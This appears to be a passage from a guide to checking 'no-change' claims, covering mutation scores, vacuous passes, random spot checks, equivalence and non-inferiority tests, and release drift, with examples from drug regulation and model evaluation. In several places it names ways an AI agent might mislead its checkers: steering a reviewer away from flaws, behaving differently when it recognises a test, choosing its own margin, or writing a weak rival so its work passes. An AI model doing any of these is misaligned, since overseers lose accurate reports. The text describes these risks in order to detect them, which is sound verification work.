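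Tests can get a perfect mutation score even when the program is wrong, because the score compares each mutant with the current program rather than with the specification. Tests that record the totals the program prints today will catch any mutant that changes those totals, even if the totals are wrong. This is a risk with AI-written tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) cites research in which language models' tests often captured what a program did rather than what it should do, with less than half of the expected results correct. To support a no-change claim, the expected totals have to come from an independent source, such as a separate calculation from the tax rules.

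Testers can sometimes tell from earlier results that a suite will miss a fault, without planting the fault. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) plants realistic defects in an agent's configuration and counts one as detected if the agent's pass rate falls by more than ten points and the drop is statistically clear. Apart from random variation, a defect can lower the pass rate only through tasks that use the broken part and that the agent used to pass. If only four of 50 tasks involve refunds, an agent that can no longer give refunds loses at most eight points, so the suite will not detect the defect.

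### Damage outside the requested edit

When a developer asks an agent to change one function, the finished edit implies a no-change claim about the rest of the file. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) examined whether the tests in two code-editing benchmarks would catch a false claim of this kind. One benchmark, EDIT-Bench, has 108 core problems based on requests developers made in their daily work. The researchers could measure 91 of these problems, and in 39 of the 91 the tests ran less than three quarters of the edited lines. In 59 percent of those 39, the tests would miss changes outside the requested edit. This figure is approximate because a language model labelled the test suites and the researchers checked by hand only the four it labelled inadequate.

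One problem requires adding dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the dropout layers, so a model that adds the layers correctly but also changes the size of the network's filters passes every test. A positive control, in which someone changes a filter size on purpose and checks whether any test fails, would quickly expose this gap.

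The other benchmark, CanItEdit, requires its tests to fail on the original code and pass on the corrected code. This is a positive control for the requested edit, but it doesn't show whether the tests would catch damage elsewhere. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur say that mutation testing of the unedited code would be ideal but was impractical across so many different test set-ups.

EDIT-Bench also shows why tests need a known correct case. All 40 models failed the same 15 problems, and the researchers traced the failures on 11 of them to the benchmark. One test expected the squares of 1, 1, 1 and 2 to add up to 5, not 7. Running a correct solution through that test would have revealed the mistake.

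### Vacuous passes

Formal verification checks a property in every state that a model of a system can reach. But a property can hold merely because the situation it describes never occurs. For example, the rule that every request eventually gets an answer is true if a mistake in the model prevents devices from ever sending requests.

Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (1997) called this a vacuous pass in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas*. In their experience, typically 20 percent of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its surroundings. The figure comes from one group's hardware work in the 1990s, so it is a poor guide to the rate elsewhere, but it shows that the problem was common among specialists.

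Their method of detecting vacuous passes alters the specification instead of the program. In the simplest case, it replaces the rule's conclusion with something impossible. The new rule is that whenever a device sends a request, the impossible happens, which can be true only if no device ever sends one. If the new rule also passes, the original passed vacuously. If it fails, the tool produces a counterexample, which is useful as an example of a run in which a device sends a request and the original rule holds.

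Ordinary tests can also pass because there was nothing to check. "Every order that combines a gift card with a discount has the right total" was true of last month's invoices, because there were no such orders. An agent can guard against this by reporting how many cases met the condition, as in "no errors in 0 such orders."

### Random spot checks

Sometimes the checker can't plant faults, or an AI system is presenting its own work and might steer the checker away from the bad parts. Choosing what to check at random can then give a known probability of detecting a fault. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a language model that presents a proposed conference schedule as free of conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, for example that a speaker named Lee is not in two sessions at once. She then draws one at random,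 asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

If the schedule breaks at least one of J requirements, each draw has at least a 1/J chance of picking a broken one. The model cannot lower that chance, because it does not control the draw, the list or the records.

Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one. Each draw then misses it with probability 0.95, and n independent draws all miss it with probability

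0.95ⁿ

The chance of missing the conflict is 5.1 percent after 58 draws and 4.85 percent after 59, so the organiser needs 59 draws to bring it below 5 percent. Checking all 20 requirements once takes fewer checks and would find the conflict for certain. Random draws are useful when the list is long and a bad schedule would break many requirements. If it broke 100 of 1,000 requirements, 29 draws would be enough.

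Every extra check is another chance for the organiser to reject a good schedule by mistake. If she gets 99 in 100 comparisons right, her chance of completing 59 without a slip is 55 percent. Zhang and colleagues also work out a case with 100 requirements and a person who carries out nine in ten checks correctly. That person needs 332 passed checks to reach the 5 percent limit, or 1,663 if only a fifth of the checks are random and the rest follow up on whatever looks suspicious. The second number is higher because the calculation counts only the random checks as evidence. The probability that a follow-up check detects a conflict is unknown, although following up suspicions may well be the better way to find one.

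### Planted threats and rare targets

Airport security plants faults during ordinary work. Software inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and afterwards notifies the screener that the threat was artificial. The share of these images that a screener catches estimates that screener's probability of detecting a real threat. The practice also gives screeners a reason to stay attentive.

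Measuring this during ordinary work matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and other colleagues later found the same tendency in newly trained airport screeners. A checker can therefore do much better on a test in which half the items are faulty than in ordinary work, where faults are rare.

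Planted targets can also reduce the problem they measure. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep up their performance when targets became rare again.

A language model that reviews each patch in a fresh conversation may escape this effect because it has no memory of how rare faults have been, but the people who read its reports don't escape it. A developer who has seen two hundred correct "no change needed" reports in a row is in much the same position as the screener. Planting an occasional false report would show whether anyone still reads the reports.

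### Are planted faults too easy?

All of this depends on planted faults being about as hard to find as real ones, which they may not be. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* cites one study in which faults planted by hand behaved differently from real ones, and another in which the link between mutation score and real faults weakened sharply once the researchers controlled for the size of the test suite.

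Simulations by Zhang and colleagues, run for another purpose, allow a direct comparison between planted errors and a model's own errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to 198 difficult science questions. When the researchers gave Sonnet the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6 to 9 percent of runs, depending on the instructions. When Sonnet's own first answer was wrong, Haiku accepted it unchanged in 7 of 47 cases, or 15 percent. The numbers are small, but the gap is plausible because the planted errors were spread over all the questions, while Sonnet's own errors presumably clustered on the hard ones, where Haiku is also weak.

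On a harder exam, the same pair did much worse. Haiku accepted 32 percent of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and 25 percent of its right ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. A control on easy questions would not have shown this.

The evidence is more reassuring for software. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), a study at Google, found strong evidence that tests that catch planted faults would also catch real ones. Google's system plants at most one fault per line, so the result doesn't depend on trying every possible change.

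*What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at Facebook, describes earlier research that was positive overall but found that the standard changes do not expose certain types of real fault. Omissions are an obvious difficulty. If the developers of the invoice program forgot that customers can combine gift cards with discounts, the program has no code for that case for the tool to alter.

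The best remedy is to use real faults from the project's own past, as with the March version of the invoice program. Testers can also measure whether their planted faults are too easy. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* defines the difficulty of a fault as the share of tests that do not trigger it. If half the tests trigger the typical planted fault but only one in fifty triggers the typical past bug, the planted faults are too easy to represent real ones.

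Kaur warns that a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Using faults taken from real work makes this recognition less likely but cannot rule it out.

If planted faults are easier to find than real ones, a check that catches 95 percent of them may catch well below 95 percent of real faults. Missing most of the planted faults would still show that the check is weak, because it would miss an even larger share of the real ones.

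## Equivalence tests: showing that any difference is too small to matter

A sensitive check finds small differences almost everywhere. When a company replaces a language model with a newer or cheaper version, some answers will change, so it would be false to claim that nothing changed. The company needs to know whether the change is small enough to ignore, meaning that any remaining difference is smaller than a stated margin (reading (c)). Statisticians have a standard test for this, but people often use a different test that cannot support the claim.

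### Why "no significant difference" proves little

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that two things do not differ, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the data. If that would happen less than 5 percent of the time, researchers call the difference significant and reject the assumption. Otherwise they do not reject it, but this may be only because they had too little data.

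*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. The trial had only a 5 percent chance of finding a significant difference if a worthwhile one existed. It found none, and the researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

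A significance test at the 5 percent level raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is no difference. Here the detection probability was also 5 percent, so the likelihood ratio for a non-significant result is 0.95/0.95, or 1, and the result was no evidence either way.

The same mistake can make an effective treatment look useless. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, given to prevent a second heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, but together the trials showed a 22 percent reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to recognise the value of the main drug, streptokinase, because most of the trials had not reached significance.

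Despite decades of warnings, researchers still treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and the claim was almost always based on a non-significant result. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* criticises a laboratory study of viruses in wild salmon for rejecting three hypotheses about harm to the fish because its results were non-significant.

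With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. But a small, noisy test makes "no change" easier to report, just as an insensitive drug trial makes it easier to report no difference between treatments.

Drug companies once tried to repair the test by also requiring that the study have an estimated 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that mattered. If it did, and the difference it found was not significant, they could call two versions of a drug equivalent. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) shows that a study can fail this test because it is more precise. Suppose that differences of up to 20 units do not matter, and that two small studies each measure a difference of 10. The first has a standard error of 6 units (the typical size of its chance error), and the second has a standard error of 2.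 The first passes because a difference of 10 could easily be chance. The second fails because its difference is significant, even though it is much better evidence that the true difference is below 20.

### Reversing the assumption

The two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is at least as large as the margin. Now the data have to contradict that assumption before anyone can claim equivalence. The steps are:

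1. Declare the margin, m, before collecting data.
2. Test whether the data contradict a true difference of −m or lower.
3. Test whether the data contradict a true difference of +m or higher.
4. Conclude that the two things are equivalent only if both tests succeed, each at the 5 percent level.

If D is the measured difference and SE is its standard error, both of these must hold:

(D + m) / SE ≥ t and (m − D) / SE ≥ t

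In large samples t is 1.645. The two conditions hold exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval, D ± t × SE, lies between −m and +m. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test allows a 5 percent error at one end. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5 percent, since the true difference cannot be both below −m and above +m.

Under this procedure, Schuirmann's noisy study fails and his precise study passes, as they should. His samples are small, so the critical value of t is 1.81. The interval for the noisy study runs from −0.9 to 20.9, which crosses the margin of 20. The interval for the precise study runs from 6.4 to 13.6, which is within the margin.

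Researchers can run both kinds of test on the same data, and Lakens lists the four possible outcomes. The table illustrates them with invented intervals and a margin of 2 points.

| 90 percent interval for the difference | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 to 1.2 | No | Yes |
| 0.6 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 2.5 to 5.5 | Yes | No |
| −3 to 4 | No | No |

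In the second row, the difference is real but too small to matter. In the last row, the study is too imprecise to answer either question. If an agent reports only "no significant difference", its result could belong in the first row or the last. A study in the last row might pass if researchers repeated it with more data.

### The rule for generic drugs

Regulators use this procedure to decide whether a generic drug can replace the original. Researchers give volunteers both versions and measure the drug's total amount and peak concentration in the blood. The current international guideline is *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024), from ICH, the council that harmonises drug rules between countries. The guideline's draft, quoted in the online discussion *ICH M13A*, says that the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two versions' averages should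 lie between 80 and 125 percent.

In the United States the limits date from 1992, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation. FDA's current advice on the statistics is *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), which replaced a version from 2001.

The upper limit, 125 percent, is 1 divided by the lower limit, 80 percent, so it makes no difference which drug is on top of the ratio. A company can't easily get approval for a generic that delivers 20 percent less, because the whole confidence interval has to fit inside the limits. If the uncertainty in a study is a factor of 1.1 in either direction, the measured ratio has to be between 88 and 114 percent.

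Some drugs become dangerous or useless when the dose is slightly off, so a margin that is safe for a headache pill may be too wide for them. RAPS reports that the FDA's draft guidance asked companies making these drugs to meet the ordinary limits and also pass a second test, which accounts for how much the original drug's own effect varies.

### Two model versions with the same score

Suppose a developer declares a margin of 2 points, then gives two versions of a model the same 200 test questions. The versions get the same score, but 12 answers went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, which together make up 12 percent of the questions.

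Each question contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the difference between the versions. These contributions average zero, so their variance is just the share that are not zero, which is 0.12. With n questions, the 90 percent interval is

0 ± 1.645 × √(0.12 / n)

With 200 questions, the interval is about plus or minus 4 points. This is wider than the margin, so the tie does not establish that the versions are equivalent. If the developer asks 2,000 questions and the versions again tie and disagree on 12 percent of them, the interval shrinks to about plus or minus 1.3 points, and the versions pass the equivalence test. An ordinary significance test would find no difference in either case.

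Lakens gives a formula for the sample size, which for paired questions like these becomes

n = p × (z₁ + z₂)² / m²

Here p is the share of questions on which the versions disagree, and m is the margin written as a fraction. z₁ is 1.645, for a 5 percent risk of wrongly declaring equivalence, and z₂ is 1.282, for an 80 percent chance that two truly equal versions will pass. The formula splits the remaining 20 percent risk of failing into 10 percent at each end, because chance can push the measured difference towards either margin. With 12 percent disagreement and a 2-point margin, n is about 2,570.

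The developer with 2,000 questions was therefore a little lucky. Two truly equal versions would pass a test of that size only about 65 percent of the time, because their scores usually differ slightly by chance.

Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of questions needed, to about 10,300. The formula also assumes that the true difference is zero. If the new version is actually 1 point worse, it is only 1 point from the edge of a 2-point margin, and the developer needs about 7,400 questions instead of 2,570.

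Asking both versions the same questions greatly reduces the number needed. If each version answered a different random set and got about half right, the variance would be 0.5 instead of 0.12, and each would have to answer about four times as many questions.

### Equal averages can hide changed answers

Churn is the share of items whose result changes between two versions, in either direction. In the example above, churn is 12 percent and the net difference is zero, because the new errors and the new successes cancel out.

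*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) measured churn in models compressed by storing their internal numbers less precisely. It used public records of individual answers to make 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. Median churn was 12 percent, more than five times the median net difference of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models still got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

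At a margin of 2 points, most of these comparisons were inconclusive. By Singh's counts, 121 passed the equivalence test and 390 showed a significant difference, with 11 counted in both groups. The other 1,207, or 71 percent, did neither. The records are not a representative sample of compressed models, since many come from volunteers who chose what to submit to a public leaderboard and the rest come from a single vendor.

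Churn is also the p in the sample-size formula, so the number of questions needed depends on how often the versions disagree rather than on how hard the questions are. GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, had median churn of 4.8 percent. MMLU, an easier exam across many subjects, had 14 percent, so it needs nearly three times as many questions.

Cancellation can be even stronger when both models are compressed. Singh compared two popular compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, using four models and two tests. The typical churn was more than 12 times the net difference. In one case the compressed models scored 74.3 and 73.7 percent, but their results differed on 17.7 percent of the questions. Both methods adjust the compressed model using a small sample of text, and Singh gave them the same five samples in turn. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, changing the sample changed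 which method scored higher, so a developer who tried only one sample could easily have picked the worse method.

An average can hide changes in graded scores too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied the effect of updating an AI model that scores research proposals. After a switch from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the average score on 220 proposals fell by only 0.11 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero. But the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Of the proposals the old version had ranked in the top 30 percent, 39 percent dropped out of that group. After a different update, to Mistral-Small 3.2, the judge gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score.

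Some of this churn would occur without any update, because a model that answers with some randomness can give different answers to the same question. Zhang and Yang measured this variation by having each version score the proposals twice. In all three updates they studied, the order of the proposals changed more between versions than between repeated runs of the same version. Any developer can run the old version twice and subtract the churn between those runs from the churn that follows an update.

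Whether the remaining churn matters depends on who relies on the answers. Someone choosing a model for general use may care only about the average. A shop whose agent used to handle refunds correctly will care if the new errors are all in refunds, even if the agent has improved by the same amount elsewhere. That shop needs a separate test for refunds, with its own margin, or a limit on how many answers may go from right to wrong.

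### Sixteen published claims and no margins

Singh also audited published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. Of 17 candidates from research papers, documentation released with models, and software vendors' pages, 16 met the audit's rules. None of the 16 stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words, such as "negligible", and the other six gave a measured result rather than a tolerance. None came with the individual answers for the tasks the claim was about, so no outsider could calculate the churn or run the paired test. For five, too little was published for any numerical assessment.

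By Singh's calculation, ten of the remaining 11 evaluations had enough questions for a 2-point margin and the last fell only slightly short, so a lack of questions was not the main failing. But the calculation requires too few questions, because it does not split the risk of failing between the two ends of the margin as Lakens's formula does. The 1,855 questions that Singh recommends for typical churn give about a 60 percent chance of passing, not the stated 80. The correct requirements are nearly 40 percent higher, so some of the ten might be too small. Singh also had to estimate churn from other models, because none of the sources reported it.

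The audit doesn't show that any of the claims are false, and 16 sources are too few to say how common the problem is. Singh proposes that future claims meet a five-line standard:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report churn beside the net difference.
4. State how many items the test used and how many it needed.
5. Release the result for each item.

An agent that claims to have reorganised a program without affecting its results could supply all five lines. The last is easy to supply, since the results for a few thousand items fit in a file of a few megabytes, and it lets someone with a stricter margin rerun the test.

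Both versions also have to go through the same scoring procedure. Singh found that changing only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's output raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 23.2 to 56.6 percent. An agent that had changed the filter and the model together could not have told which change raised the score.

### Who sets the margin, and when

Schuirmann insists that the margin be set by experts in medicine and drug science, "not by the statistician!" The test can show that a difference is below 2 points, but not that 2 points are unimportant. For software, whoever the errors will harm should make that decision, because an agent that picks its own margin is deciding how much damage its own work may do. A 2-point margin may be harmless on a general knowledge test, but for a shop that sends out 40,000 discounted invoices a month, it would allow 800 more wrong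 ones.

Lakens says that psychologists with no theoretical or practical reason for choosing a margin can use the smallest difference they have the resources to detect, which is about 0.41 standard deviations with 100 people in each of two groups. He acknowledges that a smaller effect might still matter to some people. This fallback suits exploratory research better than no-change claims, because an agent that can run fewer tests would get a wider margin, however serious the errors.

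The developer also has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they can always find one that the data will pass. The comparison with 200 questions fails with a margin of 2 points but passes with 5, so a developer who saw the interval first could pass the test by choosing 5.

Zhang and Yang had this problem and were open about it. In one experiment, they gave the old and new judges the same facts about each proposal to see whether their scores would move closer together. The effect was 0.06 standard deviations, and the smallest margin the result could pass was 0.143. Because they had taken that margin from the data, they did not claim equivalence and instead called it an "exclusion bound", meaning that the data rule out effects of that size or larger. In another experiment the bound was 0.427, and they recommended reading the result as inconclusive.

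An exclusion bound is useful to a reader who has already chosen a margin. If they decided beforehand that effects below 0.2 do not matter, a bound of 0.143 will satisfy them. But the bound is not itself a reason to think that 0.143 is small enough.

Singh's own audit shows how much the choice of margin can alter a conclusion. For ten days, the published version used the largest difference each source had reported as that source's margin, and by that standard four claims rested on too few questions. Singh then withdrew those margins, because nobody had adopted the measured differences as tolerances, and returned to the 2-point margin registered before the audit. Under that margin, only one claim rested on too few questions.

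### Equivalent to a faulty baseline

Like a mutation score, an equivalence test compares two versions with each other, not with a specification. Suppose an agent rewrites the March version of the invoice program and shows that every total matches the old one to the cent. The rewrite passes the test however small the margin, but it still prints the wrong totals the customer complained about.

In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated how closely ten chatbots' answers to 62 questions matched reference answers that experts had approved. On a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 100 (complete mismatch), eight of the chatbots scored between 77.6 and 80.5. Every pair among the eight was equivalent within the 5-point margin the researchers had set in advance, and 24 of the 28 pairs were equivalent within 3 points. But the average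 rating of each was between "completely unfaithful" and "mostly unfaithful".

The other two models, Claude and Gemini, scored 47 and 49, so the raters could distinguish better matches from worse ones, and the other eight models' similar scores were not just the result of an insensitive test. A poor score does not necessarily mean a wrong answer, because a good answer can differ from the reference. Still, a company that replaced one of the eight with another could truthfully report that quality had not changed, but that report would not be evidence that the quality was good.

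An equivalence test can support a claim that the new version is correct if there is separate evidence that the old version is. If earlier tests showed that the old version is right on at least 97 percent of cases, and an equivalence test on the same kind of cases shows that the new version is within 2 percentage points of it, then the new version is right on at least 95 percent. If each of those two results has a 5 percent risk of being wrong, the combined risk is at most 10 percent. If each later release is compared only with the one before it, each could lose another 2 points, and these losses can add up over many releases.

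## Non-inferiority tests: showing that one option is not worse

People usually want to rule out a serious loss, and a non-inferiority test does only that. It can show that one option is not worse than another by more than the margin, however much better it may be. A new model that answers far more questions correctly than the old one fails an equivalence test because the difference lies outside the margin, even though few people would object to the improvement.

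Suppose higher scores are better. T is the score of the option that has to pass the test, C is the score of its rival, and M is the margin. The test starts from the assumption that the first option is worse by at least the margin:

C − T ≥ M

The test rejects this assumption if the upper end of the confidence interval for C − T is below M. Drug regulators normally use a 95 percent interval, which leaves a 2.5 percent risk of passing an option that is worse by the full margin. The same interval can support two other claims.

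| Claim | Where the whole interval for C − T must lie |
|---|---|
| The option is better (superiority) | Below 0 |
| The option is not worse by more than the margin (non-inferiority) | Below M |
| The two options differ by less than the margin (equivalence) | Between −M and M |

With a margin of 2 points, an interval from 0.3 to 1.7 passes the non-inferiority test. It also lies entirely above zero, so the data show the option is worse. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes a case like this and warns that a pass only rarely justifies calling two drugs equivalent or similar. An agent with such a result should report both that the option passed and that it is worse.

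A non-inferiority test needs less data than an equivalence test because it tests only one side. Singh's 1,855 questions are too few for an equivalence test but just enough for a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin, 12 percent churn, a 5 percent risk of error and an 80 percent chance of passing an equally good version. With the regulators' 2.5 percent risk of error, the test needs about 2,355 questions.

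### How drug regulators set the margin

Researchers usually run non-inferiority trials when a placebo would be unethical, for instance because an existing drug saves lives. Without a placebo group, regulators can conclude that the new drug works only if they know from earlier trials how much better the old drug is than a placebo. The FDA shows the calculation for reteplase, a drug for heart attacks that researchers compared with the older streptokinase:

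1. Pool the earlier placebo trials of streptokinase. It lowered the death rate by an estimated 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the 95 percent interval was 2.1. No margin may be larger than 2.1 points, because a drug that loses the whole effect may be no better than a placebo.
2. Decide how much of the effect a new drug must preserve. Here the answer was at least half, which set the margin at 1.05 points.
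3. Run the new trial, and check that the interval for the increase in deaths with reteplase stays below 1.05 points.

The trial met that condition, and the FDA approved the drug. If the assumptions hold, reteplase lowers the death rate by at least 1.05 points compared with a placebo, although the trial had no placebo group.

The 2.1 points come from old trials, so the calculation assumes that the old drug still has the effect it had then. This is called the constancy assumption. The FDA's example of a doubtful case is ACE inhibitors for heart failure. They reduced deaths when doctors added them to the treatments of the time, but patients now also take newer drugs, and nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors still add the same benefit. Suppose that better care had cut the benefit of streptokinase to 0.9 points. A new drug that was 1 point worse than streptokinase could then pass at a margin of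 1.05 and still be worse than a placebo.

The newest European text is the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft whose consultation closed in May 2026. In its worked example, the old drug beats a placebo by 10 to 16 points, so a margin of 4 preserves at least (10 − 4)/10, or 60 percent, of the effect. The agency advises a stricter margin when researchers expect some departure from constancy, meaning that the old drug's effect may differ from what earlier trials found. It adds that preserving a set share of the effect does not by itself justify a margin medically, because losing half the benefit of a very effective drug may be a large loss.

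If researchers cannot run a trial large enough for a proper margin, the agency wants them to admit that they cannot show non-inferiority, instead of picking a margin they can achieve. Lakens, by contrast, allows psychologists to pick an achievable margin as a fallback.

Carelessness can also produce a false pass. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10 percent of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the risk of a false pass can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. A configuration mistake that sends 10 percent of test questions to the wrong version of a program could have a similar effect.

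### Testing the decision to keep something

A non-inferiority test can support a decision to leave something alone even when nobody can show that it is correct. Suppose the shop's AI assistant answers customers' questions, and a developer proposes a rewrite of its instructions. No specification covers every question a customer might ask, and the assistant gets some answers wrong, so an agent cannot certify the current instructions as correct. But the agent can test whether keeping them is worse than adopting the rewrite by more than 2 points, the margin the shop has set.

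The agent runs both versions on 2,000 past questions, and staff judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them. The current instructions produce 1,680 good answers and the rewrite 1,690. The results differ on 200 questions, where the current instructions give the good answer on 95 and the rewrite on 105. Keeping the current instructions therefore loses 0.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.9 to 1.9. The upper end is below the 2-point margin, so the current instructions pass the test. With only 400 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from −2.6 to 3.6, and they would not pass.

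The table shows these two results and two other possible ones. The last column is for the reverse test, which the rewrite passes only if the data show that it is no more than 2 points worse than the current version.

| Loss from keeping the current version (points) | Does keeping it pass? | Does the rewrite pass? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 to 1.9 | Yes | Yes |
| −2.6 to 3.6 | No | No |
| 0.8 to 3.6 | No | Yes |
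| −3.6 to −0.8 | Yes | No |

In the second row, neither option passes, so the decision depends on which one has to. If the rewrite must pass before anyone adopts it, the current instructions stay. If the current instructions must pass before the agent may keep them, the rewrite replaces them. The starting assumption changes with the option being tested, and 400 questions are too few to reject it in either case.

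For a no-change claim of type (e), that leaving something alone is better than any change on offer, the current version must be the one tested for non-inferiority, because the claim is about keeping it. A pass supports a slightly weaker claim, that the current version is worse than the rewrite by no more than the margin, if at all. If the rewrite is tested instead and fails, that may be a good practical reason not to adopt it, but it is not evidence that the current version is as good.

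The margin in this test is the loss the shop would accept to avoid the work and risk of a change, so it is tempting to widen it. The FDA says that a wider margin may be justified if the trial drug proves to have another important advantage, such as safety. The European Medicines Agency does not let researchers widen the margin in advance on the basis of advantages they only assume. The stricter European rule is better for agents, because an agent could say of nearly any change that "the rewrite might introduce new bugs," which is an assumed advantage of keeping the current version.

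Almost any version passes if the rival is bad enough, so an agent that writes the rival itself could clear the present version by writing a poor one. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* warns that comparing two unproven therapies typically teaches researchers little. The comparison is enough for a shop that only has to choose between two sets of instructions. To conclude that the assistant helps customers, the shop needs separate evidence that the rival would help them, just as the FDA needs the old placebo trials.

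### Ten releases, each slightly worse

If a team tests each release only against the one before, performance can keep falling without any release failing its test. With a margin of one point, ten releases in a row can pass and together lose almost ten points. Researchers who study drug trials call this drift bio-creep.

Larger tests do not prevent it, because they only make the team more certain that each loss is below the margin. A release that is worse by the full point has only a 2.5 percent chance of passing. But if each release is half a point worse than the last, and the team uses 50,000 questions with 10 percent churn, each release passes 94 percent of the time. All ten would pass more than half the time, for a total loss of five points.

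Medicine has the same problem. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns that stents and artificial valves can gradually get worse if researchers test each new generation only against the last and allow some loss each time.

How fast quality declines depends on how many of the candidates are worse. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials and simulated each trial 10,000 times. When they assumed that 69 percent of new treatments were truly worse than the old ones, 56 percent of the treatments that passed the typical trial were still worse, because its margin was so wide. When they assumed that half were worse, an average of 36 percent of the treatments that passed were worse. The treatments were hypothetical, and "worse" includes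 tiny differences, but the results show that many trials filter out few of the worse treatments.

Software makes drift easier because developers can update it often and with little effort. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers of medical AI update their products under a protocol agreed in advance, without a new review each time. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies what such a protocol should require. Its basic rule requires an update to be non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one.

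Even that rule permits drift if each update is compared with the version just before it. For example, a program that reads scans might have a margin of 2 points on both its detection probability and the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. One update gains half a point on the first measure and loses 1.5 points on the second, and the next update does the reverse. Both updates satisfy the rule, but together they lower each measure by a point. After ten updates in this pattern, each measure is five points lower.

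### Comparing with a fixed reference

The usual remedy is to compare every release with the same early version. In the series that loses half a point each time, the second update would be one point below the original and have only a 2.5 percent chance of passing. *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends basing margins for migraine drugs at least partly on the reference drug's original placebo trials, and not only on its result in a later comparison.

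But a fixed reference protects only the original standard. If the first version scored 80 percent and the current one scores 90, a release that scores 80 can pass despite being ten points worse than what users have now. Feng and colleagues note that comparing with the current version encourages improvement, while comparing with the first can make sense if it was already very accurate. They add that manufacturers might defend comparing with the first version by arguing that the law only requires a product to be better than having no such software.

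The reference also goes out of date. If the team reuses the first version's old score, it relies on the constancy assumption, which fails once customers ask harder questions. Running the old version again on today's questions avoids this, but someone has to maintain it, and it may not support tools that the newer versions use. In medicine, giving patients an outdated drug just to keep the comparison stable may be unethical.

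Repeated testing also raises the chance of approving a worse release. If a team tests ten releases that are each worse than the reference by the full margin, the chance that at least one passes is 22 percent, assuming independent tests. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, drift occurred regularly under policies with no overall limit on errors, including one that compared updates with the first version at a fixed error rate. Their own policies limit errors over the whole series of updates and test on newly collected data. These policies controlled the drift and still approved most useful updates, though only in a simple setting where the patients and the data source never changed.

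A team can avoid both drift and the loss of earlier gains by requiring each release to be non-inferior to the best version so far, and making a release the new reference only if it passes a superiority test. Apart from chance errors, no release can then be more than one margin below the best version.

### Cancers found after a clear mammogram

The MASAI trial in Sweden used a non-inferiority test to study missed problems directly. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal there. In the other, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them spot cancers. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that this cut the reading work by 44 percent, so even a result of "not worse" would be valuable.

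The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups and counted interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others may have grown since the screening. The margin was 20 percent, so the AI group's rate had to be less than 1.2 times the other group's.

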